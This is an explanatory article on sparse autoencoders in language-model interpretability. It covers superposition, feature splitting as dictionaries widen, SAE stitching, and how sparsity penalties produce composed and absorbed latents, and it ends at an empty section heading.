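# Feature splitting in sparse autoencoders, and whether a model's features depend on how it is analysed

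## What is a sparse autoencoder, and what would it mean for it to find a model's features?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few entries from a long learned list. People can often describe what an entry responds to, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The method is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their outputs.

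Much of the early interest in SAEs came from the idea that the list of features might be the model's own inventory of everything it represents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) say this idea led to the hope of one day verifying that a model will never lie. Two observations count against the idea. When researchers make the list longer, several narrower features often replace a single broad one, which they call feature splitting. Training the SAE again from a different random start also produces a partly different list.

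### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer computes a list of numbers called an activation vector. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model used in many sparse autoencoder experiments, the vector that passes from layer to layer (the residual stream) has 768 entries. The layers also compute other vectors internally, in which each entry is the output of one neuron.

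Some neurons respond to only one thing, but many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

So researchers look at directions in the activation space instead, each a particular mixture of neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a model represents a property by adding a multiple of a fixed vector to its activations:

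$$\mathbf{x} \approx \sum_j a_j \mathbf{w}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation vector, $\mathbf{w}_j$ is the direction for property $j$, and $a_j$ measures how strongly the property is present. Decent evidence supports this hypothesis in particular cases. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) cites work by Marks and Tegmark, who found one direction that separates true from false statements across many topics. However, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

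A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably tracks far more properties than that. The proposed explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. High-dimensional spaces make this easier, since the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. It also helps if features are sparse, meaning rarely present. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active features than neurons and far fewer neurons than features.

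In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case, in which a single number, $h = a_1 - a_2$, stores two features, $a_1$ and $a_2$, that are each either 0 or 1. The positive part of $h$ gives the first feature and the positive part of $-h$ gives the second, unless both features are present at once and cancel. If each is present independently with probability $p$, both are present with probability $p^2$, so features that each appear on 1% of inputs cancel on one input in ten thousand. A purely linear readout recovers at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are.

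Networks do learn such arrangements. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged them as a pentagon.

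That demonstration used toy models, and superposition remains a hypothesis for language models. Polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because they can also occur without it. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along perpendicular directions, each at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, both neurons respond to both features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and still found polysemantic neurons.

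### The autoencoder

If activations really are sparse sums of feature directions, one can try to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. An SAE does this in two steps. For an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ entries, an encoder computes $m$ numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the vector from them:

$$\mathbf{z} = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

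$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i \mathbf{d}_i$$

The $m$ entries of the dictionary are the latents. Latent $i$ consists of an encoder vector (row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$), which helps to determine when the latent is active, and a decoder direction $\mathbf{d}_i$ (column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$), which is what it adds to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets most of the $z_i$ to zero. Training adjusts all the weights and biases to minimise a loss of the form

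$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{z})$$

where $S$ penalises activity among the latents and $\lambda$ sets the price. Some designs drop the penalty and enforce sparsity through $\sigma$ alone.

Three quantities describe a trained autoencoder. The analyst picks the dictionary size, or width, $m$ before training. L0 is the average number of latents active per input. Reconstruction error is the squared distance between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) divide this error by the error of always guessing the average activation, so 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than guessing the average.

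Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 small. The narrowest had 768 latents, an L0 of about 35 and an unnormalised error of 2.72, while the widest had 98,304 latents, an L0 of 44 and an error of 1.14. Widening the dictionary 128-fold more than halved the error while adding only about nine active latents per input.

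The common designs differ mainly in how they keep L0 low:

- **ReLU with an L1 penalty.** ReLU replaces negative values by zero, and the penalty $S(\mathbf{z}) = \sum_i |z_i|$ pushes small activations down to zero, though it also shrinks the ones that survive.
- **TopK.** The encoder keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each input and zeroes the rest, so the analyst sets L0 directly.
- **BatchTopK.** Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the cut across a whole batch of inputs, so that L0 averages $k$ while one input may use a single latent and another more than 80.
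- **JumpReLU.** Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, give each latent its own learned threshold, below which it outputs zero, and penalise L0 itself instead of the L1 stand-in.

An SAE's encoder is deliberately weak. It is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, which is about what the model's own layers can compute. Better algorithms exist for finding sparse sums, but Bricken and colleagues worried that these might be too strong and find structure that the model itself cannot access. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, so the model is certainly not doing that. The argument is plausible, but according to Shi and colleagues, its proponents have not tested it empirically.

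Low error and low L0 also don't guarantee that the dictionary means anything. Gao and colleagues note in a footnote that, in the limiting case, an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per input can reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible activation vector. Such a dictionary would have no structure despite its optimal score. The training loss therefore doesn't fully capture what makes a dictionary a good account of a model.

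### Latents and features

Under the linear representation hypothesis, $\mathbf{x}$ is approximately a sum of feature directions $\mathbf{w}_j$. The SAE also writes $\mathbf{x}$ as an approximate sum, of decoder directions $\mathbf{d}_i$. This shared form doesn't show that the $\mathbf{d}_i$ are the $\mathbf{w}_j$, because training produces some list of $\mathbf{d}_i$ whether or not the hypothesis is true. A latent is an entry in the SAE's dictionary, while a feature is a property or variable that the model itself is said to represent. Much of the literature, including *Towards Monosemanticity*, uses "feature" for both, which presupposes that the SAE's latents correspond to the model's features.

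The Arabic-script latent that Bricken and colleagues studied shows why people identify latents with a model's features, and also why the match may be inexact. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which this latent is active. Subtracting the latent's contribution makes the model worse at predicting Arabic characters, which is good evidence that the latent captures something the model uses. But in a random sample, the latent was inactive on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and a different Arabic latent was active on exactly those five. If the model has a feature for Arabic script, this latent matches it imperfectly at best.

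A feature is harder to define. Elhage and colleagues considered counting any function of the input, but then "cat plus car" would qualify just as well as "cat". Counting only properties that people understand would exclude any that a network has discovered but people have not. They tentatively settled on properties that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to representing, and conceded that this definition is slightly circular. It also makes one network's features depend on what a larger network would do.

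A newer definition refers only to the network under study. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts a concept and causally affects that concept's expression. This definition can be tested, but it allows a concept to have more than one feature. Barez, Wu and colleagues give the example of refusal. Researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, but other, undiscovered structures may also govern refusal.

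None of this causes trouble in a toy model, because the experimenter wrote the features into the training data. Elhage and colleagues can therefore call superposition the "ground truth" of their toy networks and not just a convenient interpretation. Nobody has a list of the true features of a language model, and whether one exists is a philosophical dispute as well as an empirical one.

"The SAE found the model's features" can also mean several things. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features, and three of their grades matter most here. One can show that a feature's value is readable from the activations, that a method has recovered the feature's direction (up to the order, sign and scale of the dictionary entries), or that intervening on the feature changes the model's behaviour through the claimed pathway. Showing one of these does not establish the others. For example, a feature's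 value can be readable even when the data do not determine a unique set of directions. To claim that an SAE's dictionary is the model's own inventory of features, one must show that the SAE has recovered the directions.

### When do two latents count as the same?

Researchers have no list of a model's true features to check an SAE against, so they mostly compare SAEs with each other. An SAE's latents are in no particular order, so latent 512 in one doesn't correspond to latent 512 in another, and a comparison has to start by pairing them up. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two latents' decoder directions, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. This makes sense for SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, because their decoder directions are in the same space.

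The simplest procedure matches each latent in one SAE to the latent in the other with the highest cosine similarity, so several latents can have the same partner. Paulo and Belrose prefer a one-to-one pairing, which they compute with the Hungarian algorithm to get the highest average similarity. They call a latent shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder directions both give it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. In their data, the choice of procedure hardly changed the fraction of latents with a match.

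Many of the headline percentages in this field depend on the figure of 0.7. A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees, which is close for two directions in 768 dimensions. Two random directions there typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{768}$ in size, or 0.04, and even the best match for a random direction among 100,000 others would have a cosine of only about 0.16. Real decoder directions sit closer together than random ones. Leask and colleagues show a latent for the phrase "make sure" that has no counterpart in a smaller SAE, yet its nearest neighbours there have cosines of around 0.3, which is still well below 0.7.

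The cut-off of 0.7 is still a choice. Leask and colleagues used 0.7 for GPT-2 but 0.4 for SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B, in both cases after exploring the data. Paulo and Belrose have better grounds for a cut-off somewhere in the middle, since the cosines of their matched pairs fall into a high cluster and a low one, but that is not a reason to choose 0.7 in particular.

A match at this level also doesn't mean that two latents are the same. Suppose one SAE has perpendicular latents for "blue" and "square", and another has a single latent for "blue square" whose direction lies halfway between them. Its cosine with each is $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, so it matches both by the usual rule. Two dictionaries can therefore have a high match rate even if they divide concepts up differently.

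### What a correct list would have to be

Leask and colleagues make the hope of finding a model's own set of features precise by calling a set of units canonical if it is complete, atomic and unique. They are unsure whether such a set exists, and an SAE's failure to produce one would not settle the question, since the problem could be with the SAE.

A set of features is *complete* if it leaves none out. An SAE's dictionary is incomplete if a larger dictionary trained on the same activations contains latents that carry information the smaller one lacks.

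A set of units is *atomic* if none of them can be divided into smaller ones. A complete set need not be atomic. For example, objects that come in three colours and three shapes can be described with six units, one for each colour and each shape, or with nine, one for each combination. Both sets cover every object, but the set of nine is not atomic, because "blue square" can be divided into "blue" and "square".

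*Unique* means that there is no other equally good list of features. Lists that differ only in order or scale count as the same, since they contain the same directions. The simplest test is to train a second SAE with the same design, width and data but a different random seed, and check whether it learns the same latents.

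## What happens to the latents when the dictionary grows?

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" in 2023, after training SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same activations. These activations were 8 billion samples of neuron outputs from a transformer (the standard design for language models) with only one layer, which had 512 neurons. Most of their observations about splitting come from the dictionaries with 512, 4,096 and 16,384 latents.

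### From one base64 latent to three

Base64 encodes binary data using 64 ordinary characters, and long base64 strings are common in web pages and code. The 512-latent dictionary has one latent for them, and it seems to be active on every token of such a string. The 4,096-latent dictionary has three, which together are active on roughly the same tokens, and the 16,384-latent dictionary has many more.

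One of the three responds mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The two predict nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much less weight to further digits. This is probably a side effect of tokenization. Two adjacent digits would form a single token, so the character after a one-digit token isn't a digit.

The remaining latent was harder to interpret. Bricken and colleagues noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. The examples that activated it most contained stretches that decode to readable text, while none of the top examples for the letter and digit latents did. So the small model distinguishes base64 that encodes text from other base64, a distinction the researchers had not expected.

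The latent for "the" splits in a similar way. In the smallest dictionary, one latent responds to "the" in mathematical prose and raises the probability of general words such as "denominator", "remainder" and "theorem". The 16,384-latent dictionary has separate latents for "the" in different subjects. The machine learning one boosts "dataset" and "classifier", the one for abstract algebra and topology boosts "quotient" and "subgroup", and the one for gravitation and field theory boosts "Lagrangian" and "spacetime". A still larger dictionary has over a hundred latents that respond mainly to "the" in different contexts.

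As the dictionary grows, latents merge as well as split. Bricken and colleagues linked latents from different dictionaries if their activations were similar enough, and some latents in the larger dictionaries had links to several latents in a smaller one. The links therefore don't form a family tree in which each broad latent has its own narrower descendants. How often latents merge depends on the cut-off for drawing a link. The researchers used a similarity of about 0.4, which they chose partly to keep the diagram readable.

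In these examples the narrower latents differ in what they predict as well as in what activates them, which is decent evidence that the splits follow distinctions the model makes. Shi and colleagues describe a different kind of split in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The two names can come in only two orders, but an SAE spread this property over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no discernible theme, and the sets hardly overlapped. One would need to intervene on these latents to find out whether they play different roles in the model.

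### The conjecture of "true features"

To explain splitting, Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an idealised set of "true features" that dictionary learning would return with a dictionary of unlimited size. Many of these features would come in clusters with similar effects on the model's output, and the model would store the features in each cluster in nearly parallel directions. A small dictionary has too few latents to give each feature its own, so one latent covers a whole cluster. A larger dictionary can represent the features in that cluster with separate latents.

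On this account, a small dictionary is a summary of the model's features, and its exact width matters less than it might seem. The account also explains some odd latents in the smallest dictionary that respond to every instance of a single token, such as "P" at the start of a word. A model would gain little from using neurons for this, since it could get the same effect by learning which tokens tend to follow "P". In larger dictionaries, these latents split into many that respond to "P" in different contexts, which a model would more plausibly compute.

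However, the same paper raises the possibility that some of what a model represents varies continuously, like a position on a curved surface, and that no finite list of separate directions would describe it uniquely. In that case, according to the paper, asking for the correct number of features may not be a well-posed question.

A later theoretical result challenges the conjecture more strongly. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) considers what an unlimited dictionary would contain if training found the best possible solution under an L1 penalty. Suppose that an activation vector equals $\mathbf{d}_1 + \mathbf{d}_2$, where $\mathbf{d}_1$ and $\mathbf{d}_2$ are perpendicular unit vectors for "blue" and "square". Using both latents at strength 1 gives an L1 penalty of $1 + 1 = 2$. A single latent pointing along the sum reconstructs the vector equally well with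 a penalty of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Adding a combined latent lowers the penalty in this way whenever two latents with different directions are active together, so the best unlimited dictionary has one latent for every data point, or one for every ray from the decoder bias if several points lie on the same ray.

If this is right, an unlimited dictionary would just list the activations, whatever features the model has, unless the data lies on a few rays. When Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on points arranged in a cross, only four latents became active, one for each arm. The analysis assumes ideal sparse coding instead of an SAE's simple encoder, so a real SAE might stop splitting earlier.

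*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) tested whether splitting stops when the correct number of features has a known limit. The researchers trained small networks with 64 hidden neurons on three parity tasks (deciding whether the number of ones among four bits is odd or even), then trained SAEs with 32 to 1,024 latents. With an L1 coefficient of 0.1 or more, the measured number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a coefficient of 0.01, the number kept growing at every size tested, and with a coefficient of 10, the SAE suppressed the features entirely.

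This fits the theory reasonably well. Dorrell shows that extra latents stop helping once the remaining error on every data point is no larger than the sparsity coefficient, so a higher coefficient should end the splitting sooner. But the plateau is only reassuring because the experimenters knew roughly how many features to expect. With a language model, an analyst can't tell whether a plateau means the SAE has found all the features or the coefficient is too high for it to find more.

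### Concepts that appear only in larger dictionaries

Splitting is only part of what happens when a dictionary grows. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents, respectively, were dead, meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. The largest dictionary therefore has about 12 million live latents, and the three dictionaries differ less in live latents than in total latents.

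*Scaling Monosemanticity* reports many cases of splitting. For example, a "San Francisco" latent in the smallest dictionary, which has 1 million latents, split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The paper also reports latents with no apparent predecessor. The two larger dictionaries have a group of earthquake latents near the San Francisco ones, and nothing nearby in the smallest dictionary seems related to them. Larger dictionaries also have latents for rarer chemical elements.

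Frequency predicts fairly well which concepts get their own latent. The researchers checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. The rule held for all three dictionaries, with similar thresholds across the four categories. By extrapolation, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents.

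The dictionary's contents therefore depend predictably on its width. They may also depend on which text the analyst chooses to train the SAEs on. In this experiment, that text closely resembled Claude's own training text, so the effect of a concept's frequency in one can't be separated from the effect of its frequency in the other.

A dictionary can represent a concept without a latent devoted to it, by combining other latents. As *Scaling Monosemanticity* points out, "large non-capital city" and "in New York State" together pick out New York City. The paper found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs in its largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet can list them all. It took this as a sign that the model has many more features than the dictionary contains. But combinations of latents might represent the missing boroughs, so counting concepts with their own latents can't establish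 that a dictionary is incomplete. One has to show that it loses information that a larger dictionary keeps.

### SAE stitching

Leask and colleagues designed a method for this, called SAE stitching, which moves latents from one SAE into another and measures what happens to the reconstruction. They applied it to the eight GPT-2 small SAEs described earlier, whose widths double step by step from 768 to 98,304 latents. A stitched SAE takes a set $A$ of latents from the smaller dictionary and a set $B$ from the larger one:

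$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \bar{\mathbf{b}} + \sum_{i \in A} z_i \mathbf{d}_i + \sum_{j \in B} z'_j \mathbf{d}'_j$$

The vector $\bar{\mathbf{b}}$ is an average of the two decoder biases, weighted by how many latents come from each SAE. The biases are almost identical, so the weighting hardly matters.

Now add one latent from the larger SAE to the whole of the smaller one. Let $\mathbf{r}$ be the smaller SAE's error on some input and $\mathbf{v} = z'_j \mathbf{d}'_j$ the new latent's contribution. The squared error changes by

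$$\lVert \mathbf{r} - \mathbf{v} \rVert^2 - \lVert \mathbf{r} \rVert^2 = \lVert \mathbf{v} \rVert^2 - 2\,\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

If the smaller SAE has missed what the latent represents, $\mathbf{v}$ is part of the error, and adding it reduces that error. If the smaller SAE already reconstructs what the latent represents, adding $\mathbf{v}$ counts it twice and the error rises. Adding $\mathbf{v}$ leaves the size of the error unchanged when the existing error contains half of $\mathbf{v}$.

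Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues first sort the larger SAE's latents by their similarity to those in the smaller SAE. They call a latent *novel* if its cosine similarity with every decoder direction in the smaller SAE is below 0.7. Otherwise they call it a *reconstruction latent*, because it should mostly reconstruct what the smaller SAE already covers.

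Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) have no match above 0.7 in the 768-latent one. An earlier write-up of the method by Bussmann and Leask, in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the effect of adding each of the 1,536 latents on its own:

| Group | Error falls | Error rises |
|---|---|---|
| Novel latents (657) | 628 | 29 |
| Reconstruction latents (879) | 281 | 598 |

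The threshold works well for the novel latents, 96% of which reduce the error, but less well for the others, about a third of which also reduce it.

The "make sure" latent mentioned earlier is one of the novel ones. Without it, the smaller SAE does worse on inputs containing "make sure". Its average error is 2.70 when the latent is inactive and 3.29 when it is active. The larger SAE's error also rises, but only about half as much, from 2.23 to 2.52. Leask and colleagues found a similar pattern when they averaged over all 657 novel latents.

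Adding all 657 at once lowers the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, which closes roughly half the gap between the two SAEs. Retraining could explain some of this difference, since any two SAEs differ somewhat, but retraining alone would leave far fewer than 43% of latents unmatched. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a match above 0.7.

Reconstruction latents have to replace latents in the smaller SAE, because adding them would duplicate information it already captures. Leask and colleagues link a latent in the smaller SAE to one in the larger SAE if their cosine similarity is above the threshold. They can then replace the smaller SAE's latents in each connected group with the larger SAE's. Most individual swaps raise the error slightly, but nearly all lower L0. The larger dictionary describes much the same information with more latents in total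 and fewer active at once.

Adding the novel latents and then making the swaps let the researchers move gradually from the 768-latent SAE to the 1,536-latent one, and on through each width to 12,288. They could do the same between two SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Some connected groups contain one broad latent and several narrower ones, as in ordinary splitting. In others, a latent in the larger SAE matches several in the smaller one, which suggests it combines them. This is the merging that Bricken and colleagues had seen, but with a stricter cut-off.

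Bussmann and Leask also tried keeping only the novel latents. They started with the 768-latent SAE, went through the larger ones in order, and added every latent that had no match above 0.7 in the collection so far. After they retrained the decoder, a collection of about 40,000 latents had a lower error than the original SAE with 98,304. But the stitched SAEs use many more latents per input, which generally lowers the error. One with 10,485 latents had an L0 of about 110, compared with 44 for the ordinary 12,288-latent SAE. The comparison therefore isn't fair, and it doesn't show that most of the largest dictionary is redundant.

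These experiments are good evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete in the sense defined earlier, but they don't rule out a complete dictionary. A list of true features could exist even if every SAE so far has been too small to hold it. None of the GPT-2 dictionaries appears to be complete, since the error is still falling at the largest size, from 1.21 with 49,152 latents to 1.14 with 98,304. Leask and colleagues studied only two models, and all their dictionaries were smaller than the Claude ones.

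### What the similarity threshold leaves open

Bussmann and Leask call the threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, although it is close to the point where adding a latent starts to hurt reconstruction. Simple geometry suggests why. If an input consists only of a narrow latent's direction, at strength 1, and the smaller SAE approximates it as well as possible with one broad latent at an angle $\theta$, the squared error is $\sin^2\theta$. Once the narrow latent is added, the broad latent's contribution is surplus, and the squared error becomes $\cos^2\theta$. So the addition helps exactly when $\cos\theta$ is below $1/\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.707.

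This gives the threshold some justification, but it also shows a weakness in the test. The broad latent in this example was active and captured part of the input, yet the narrow latent still counts as novel if the angle between them is wide enough. In a discussion of their results, Bussmann and Leask report that one weekday latent in the 768-latent SAE splits into latents for individual days in the 49,152-latent SAE, and that its direction is close to the average of theirs. If the latents for the seven days had a cosine similarity of 0.3 with each other, their average would have a cosine similarity of $\sqrt{(1 + 6 \times 0.3)/7}$, or 0.63, with each of them. All seven would count as novel and would reduce the error when added, even though the smaller SAE already had a latent for days of the week.

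Leask and colleagues conclude that smaller SAEs miss some information altogether, as well as describing some too coarsely. This seems right for the "make sure" latent, whose nearest neighbours concern other things. For latents nearer the threshold, the stitching test can't distinguish a new concept from a fine division of an old one. The smaller dictionary has lost information in both cases, so it is still incomplete, but 657 is probably too high a count of new concepts.

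The crossover also varies between models. For the Gemma SAEs it is around 0.4, so latents with a best match of 0.5 or 0.6 tend to make the reconstruction worse. Presumably several latents in the smaller SAE together cover what none of them covers alone, and a test based only on the best match would miss this.

Latents can also be compared by their activations. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that the similarity of two latents' decoder directions places no limit on the similarity of their activations, or vice versa, even for SAEs that reconstruct perfectly. Two latents can point the same way but never be active on the same input, or always be active together but point in perpendicular directions. In practice the two measures often agree. For the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, Leask and colleagues found that decoder similarity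 accounts for 87% of the variance in activation similarity among pairs with a cosine above 0.5.

When a latent splits, similarity in decoder direction and similarity in activations can differ. Suppose a broad latent splits into several narrower ones that share its direction and divide its inputs between them. Each narrower latent's decoder direction matches the original perfectly. But Suvorikova and colleagues show that its activation similarity to the broad latent is $\sqrt{s}$, where $s$ is its share of the broad latent's energy (average squared activation). A latent with a tenth of the energy therefore has a similarity of 0.32. If the 0.7 threshold applied to activations instead of directions, a narrower latent would need at least 49% of the energy to count as a match, so at most two could qualify.

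Suvorikova and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no match with shares, using a method that distributes each latent's energy over the latents of the other dictionary in the way that minimizes total dissimilarity. In one pair of small SAEs trained from different seeds, two latents both responded most strongly to "mom", "dad" and "my". On stories about families, the method assigned almost 99% of one latent's energy to the other, but this made up only 55% of the other's total. Whether the two count as the same latent depends on which one the comparison starts from, and the shares can change with the kind of text the SAEs process.

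## Why does training split, hollow out or fuse features?

An SAE's training loss favours accurate reconstruction with few active latents, and has no term for whether those latents match concepts. A dictionary that matches the model's features one for one can therefore have a higher loss than one that rearranges them. Training can fuse separate features into a single latent, which is called composition. It can also leave gaps in a broad latent, so that it fails to activate on some inputs that narrower latents cover, which is called feature absorption.

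### Blue squares

Recall the objects with three colours and three shapes, which an SAE could describe with either six latents or nine. If the model represents each colour and each shape by its own unit vector, and all six vectors are perpendicular, both dictionaries reconstruct every object perfectly, but the larger one does it more cheaply:

| | Six latents | Nine latents |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per object | 2 | 1 |
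| Strength of each active latent | 1 | $\sqrt{2}$ |
| L1 cost | 2 | 1.41 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

Fusing the features reduces the L1 penalty by 29%, as in Dorrell's argument about unlimited dictionaries. A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, but fusing the features frees one of its $k$ active latents to represent something else about the input. Leask and colleagues use this example to explain why a large dictionary might contain combinations of features even if the features are independent.

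The number of combinations that get their own latents depends on the size of the dictionary. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, a dictionary needs 200 latents to represent colours and shapes separately, and 10,000 to represent every combination. A dictionary of intermediate size can add latents for combinations one at a time. Each lowers the average L1 penalty by about $0.59p$, where $p$ is the share of inputs with that combination, so common combinations should get latents first.

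Combinations of features may get latents at the expense of rare features, as Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* If one latent is available, using it for a combination with frequency $p$ lowers the loss by about $0.59\lambda p$, where $\lambda$ is the sparsity coefficient. Using it for a feature with frequency $q$ that the dictionary otherwise misses removes a squared error of 1 and adds a penalty of $\lambda$, so it lowers the loss by $(1-\lambda)q$. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, using the latent for the combination lowers the loss more when the combination is more than about 15 times as common as the rare feature. Concepts in ordinary text differ in frequency by much more than a factor of 15.

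Till explains the many latents for "the" in the same way. If the model has one feature for the word "the" and others for subjects such as mathematics and physics, an SAE can combine them into "'the' in mathematics" and "'the' in physics". These two latents share one component, so their cosine similarity would be 0.5 if all the components were perpendicular and equally strong. Bricken and colleagues had conjectured instead that the narrow latents are closer to the model's true features. Both accounts predict clusters of similar directions, so finding such clusters doesn't favour either.

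In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested whether SAEs really learn combinations of features. They trained a tiny network to store four features in two dimensions. The features came in two pairs, like two colours and two shapes, and each input contained one feature from each pair. The network stored each pair as opposite directions along one axis, and the two axes were perpendicular. SAEs trained on the network's activations mostly learned the diagonals between the axes, which correspond to combinations. The SAEs learned the diagonals even more cleanly when the strengths of the two features in an input varied independently.

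Commenters on the post objected that nothing in the SAE's training data singled out the features the experimenters had in mind. In the first experiment, both features always had the same strength, so every activation lay on a diagonal. Anders conceded that the SAEs in that experiment weren't really learning composed features, since the combinations were themselves the features of the data.

The experiment with independent strengths is harder to dismiss. If the strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the activations fill a square, and directions along the axes or along the diagonals describe them equally well. The average L1 penalty is 1 for the axes and about 0.94 for the diagonals, so it favours the diagonals, which combine the two features.

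The researchers then changed the data so that 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. By the same calculation, the original directions now have a lower sparsity penalty, about 0.63 compared with 0.77. The SAEs found them more often, but still not reliably. The sparsity penalty can't explain these failures. Training probably got stuck in a poor solution, as Till suggested in the discussion.

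These results make it less clear that toy models have known features, because the activations may not contain enough information to recover what the experimenter put into the network.

### "Starts with L" and "lion"

Absorption can occur when one feature implies another. For example, every "lion" token starts with L, so a model that represents both properties would have the activation $\mathbf{w}_{\text{L}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{lion}}$ on "lion". On "lamp", it would have $\mathbf{w}_{\text{L}}$ plus other terms. The natural dictionary has one latent for each property, and both are active on "lion".

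The sparsity penalty is lower if the "lion" latent's decoder direction includes the "starts with L" direction, because the "lion" latent can then reconstruct the whole vector alone. The "starts with L" latent then has to be inactive on "lion", or the reconstruction would count that direction twice. Its encoder can keep it inactive by subtracting the "lion" direction, which doesn't affect its response to "lamp". Someone who inspects the "starts with L" latent will see it respond to "lamp", "letter" and "lucky", and will probably conclude that it detects words starting with L.

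Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and proved that sparsity favours it. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The broad latent has the encoder vector $\mathbf{w}_{\text{L}} - \delta\mathbf{w}_{\text{lion}}$, and the narrow one has the decoder direction $\mathbf{w}_{\text{lion}} + \delta\mathbf{w}_{\text{L}}$. If the two feature directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the broad latent's activation on "lion" is $1-\delta$ and the narrow latent's is 1. The reconstruction is

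$$(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{L}} + (\mathbf{w}_{\text{lion}} + \delta\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{L}}) = \mathbf{w}_{\text{L}} + \mathbf{w}_{\text{lion}}$$

The reconstruction is perfect for every value of $\delta$, while the L1 penalty is $2-\delta$. Training can therefore lower the loss by increasing $\delta$ until the broad latent no longer activates on "lion". The proof allows the narrow latent's decoder direction to grow longer than 1, so it overstates how much absorption usually lowers the penalty. With unit decoder directions the penalty is $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which still decreases as $\delta$ increases, from 2 at $\delta = 0$ to 1.41 at $\delta = 1$.

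Absorption gives the same saving as for the blue square, but without an extra latent. The dictionary only has to be large enough to have a latent for "lion".

Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy model with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, the broader feature's latent did not respond when the narrower feature was present, and the other two latents were unaffected. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 penalty, showed the same pattern in a slightly larger toy model.

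Absorption can also be partial. When the researchers let the broad feature's strength vary, its latent activated at 0.22 instead of 1 in an example where both features were present at strength 1. The narrow latent can't adjust the two strengths separately, so the broad latent makes up the difference. Partial absorption also occurred when the narrow feature appeared without the broad one 5% of the time, so it doesn't require the broad feature to be present every time the narrow one is.

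### The first-letter experiments

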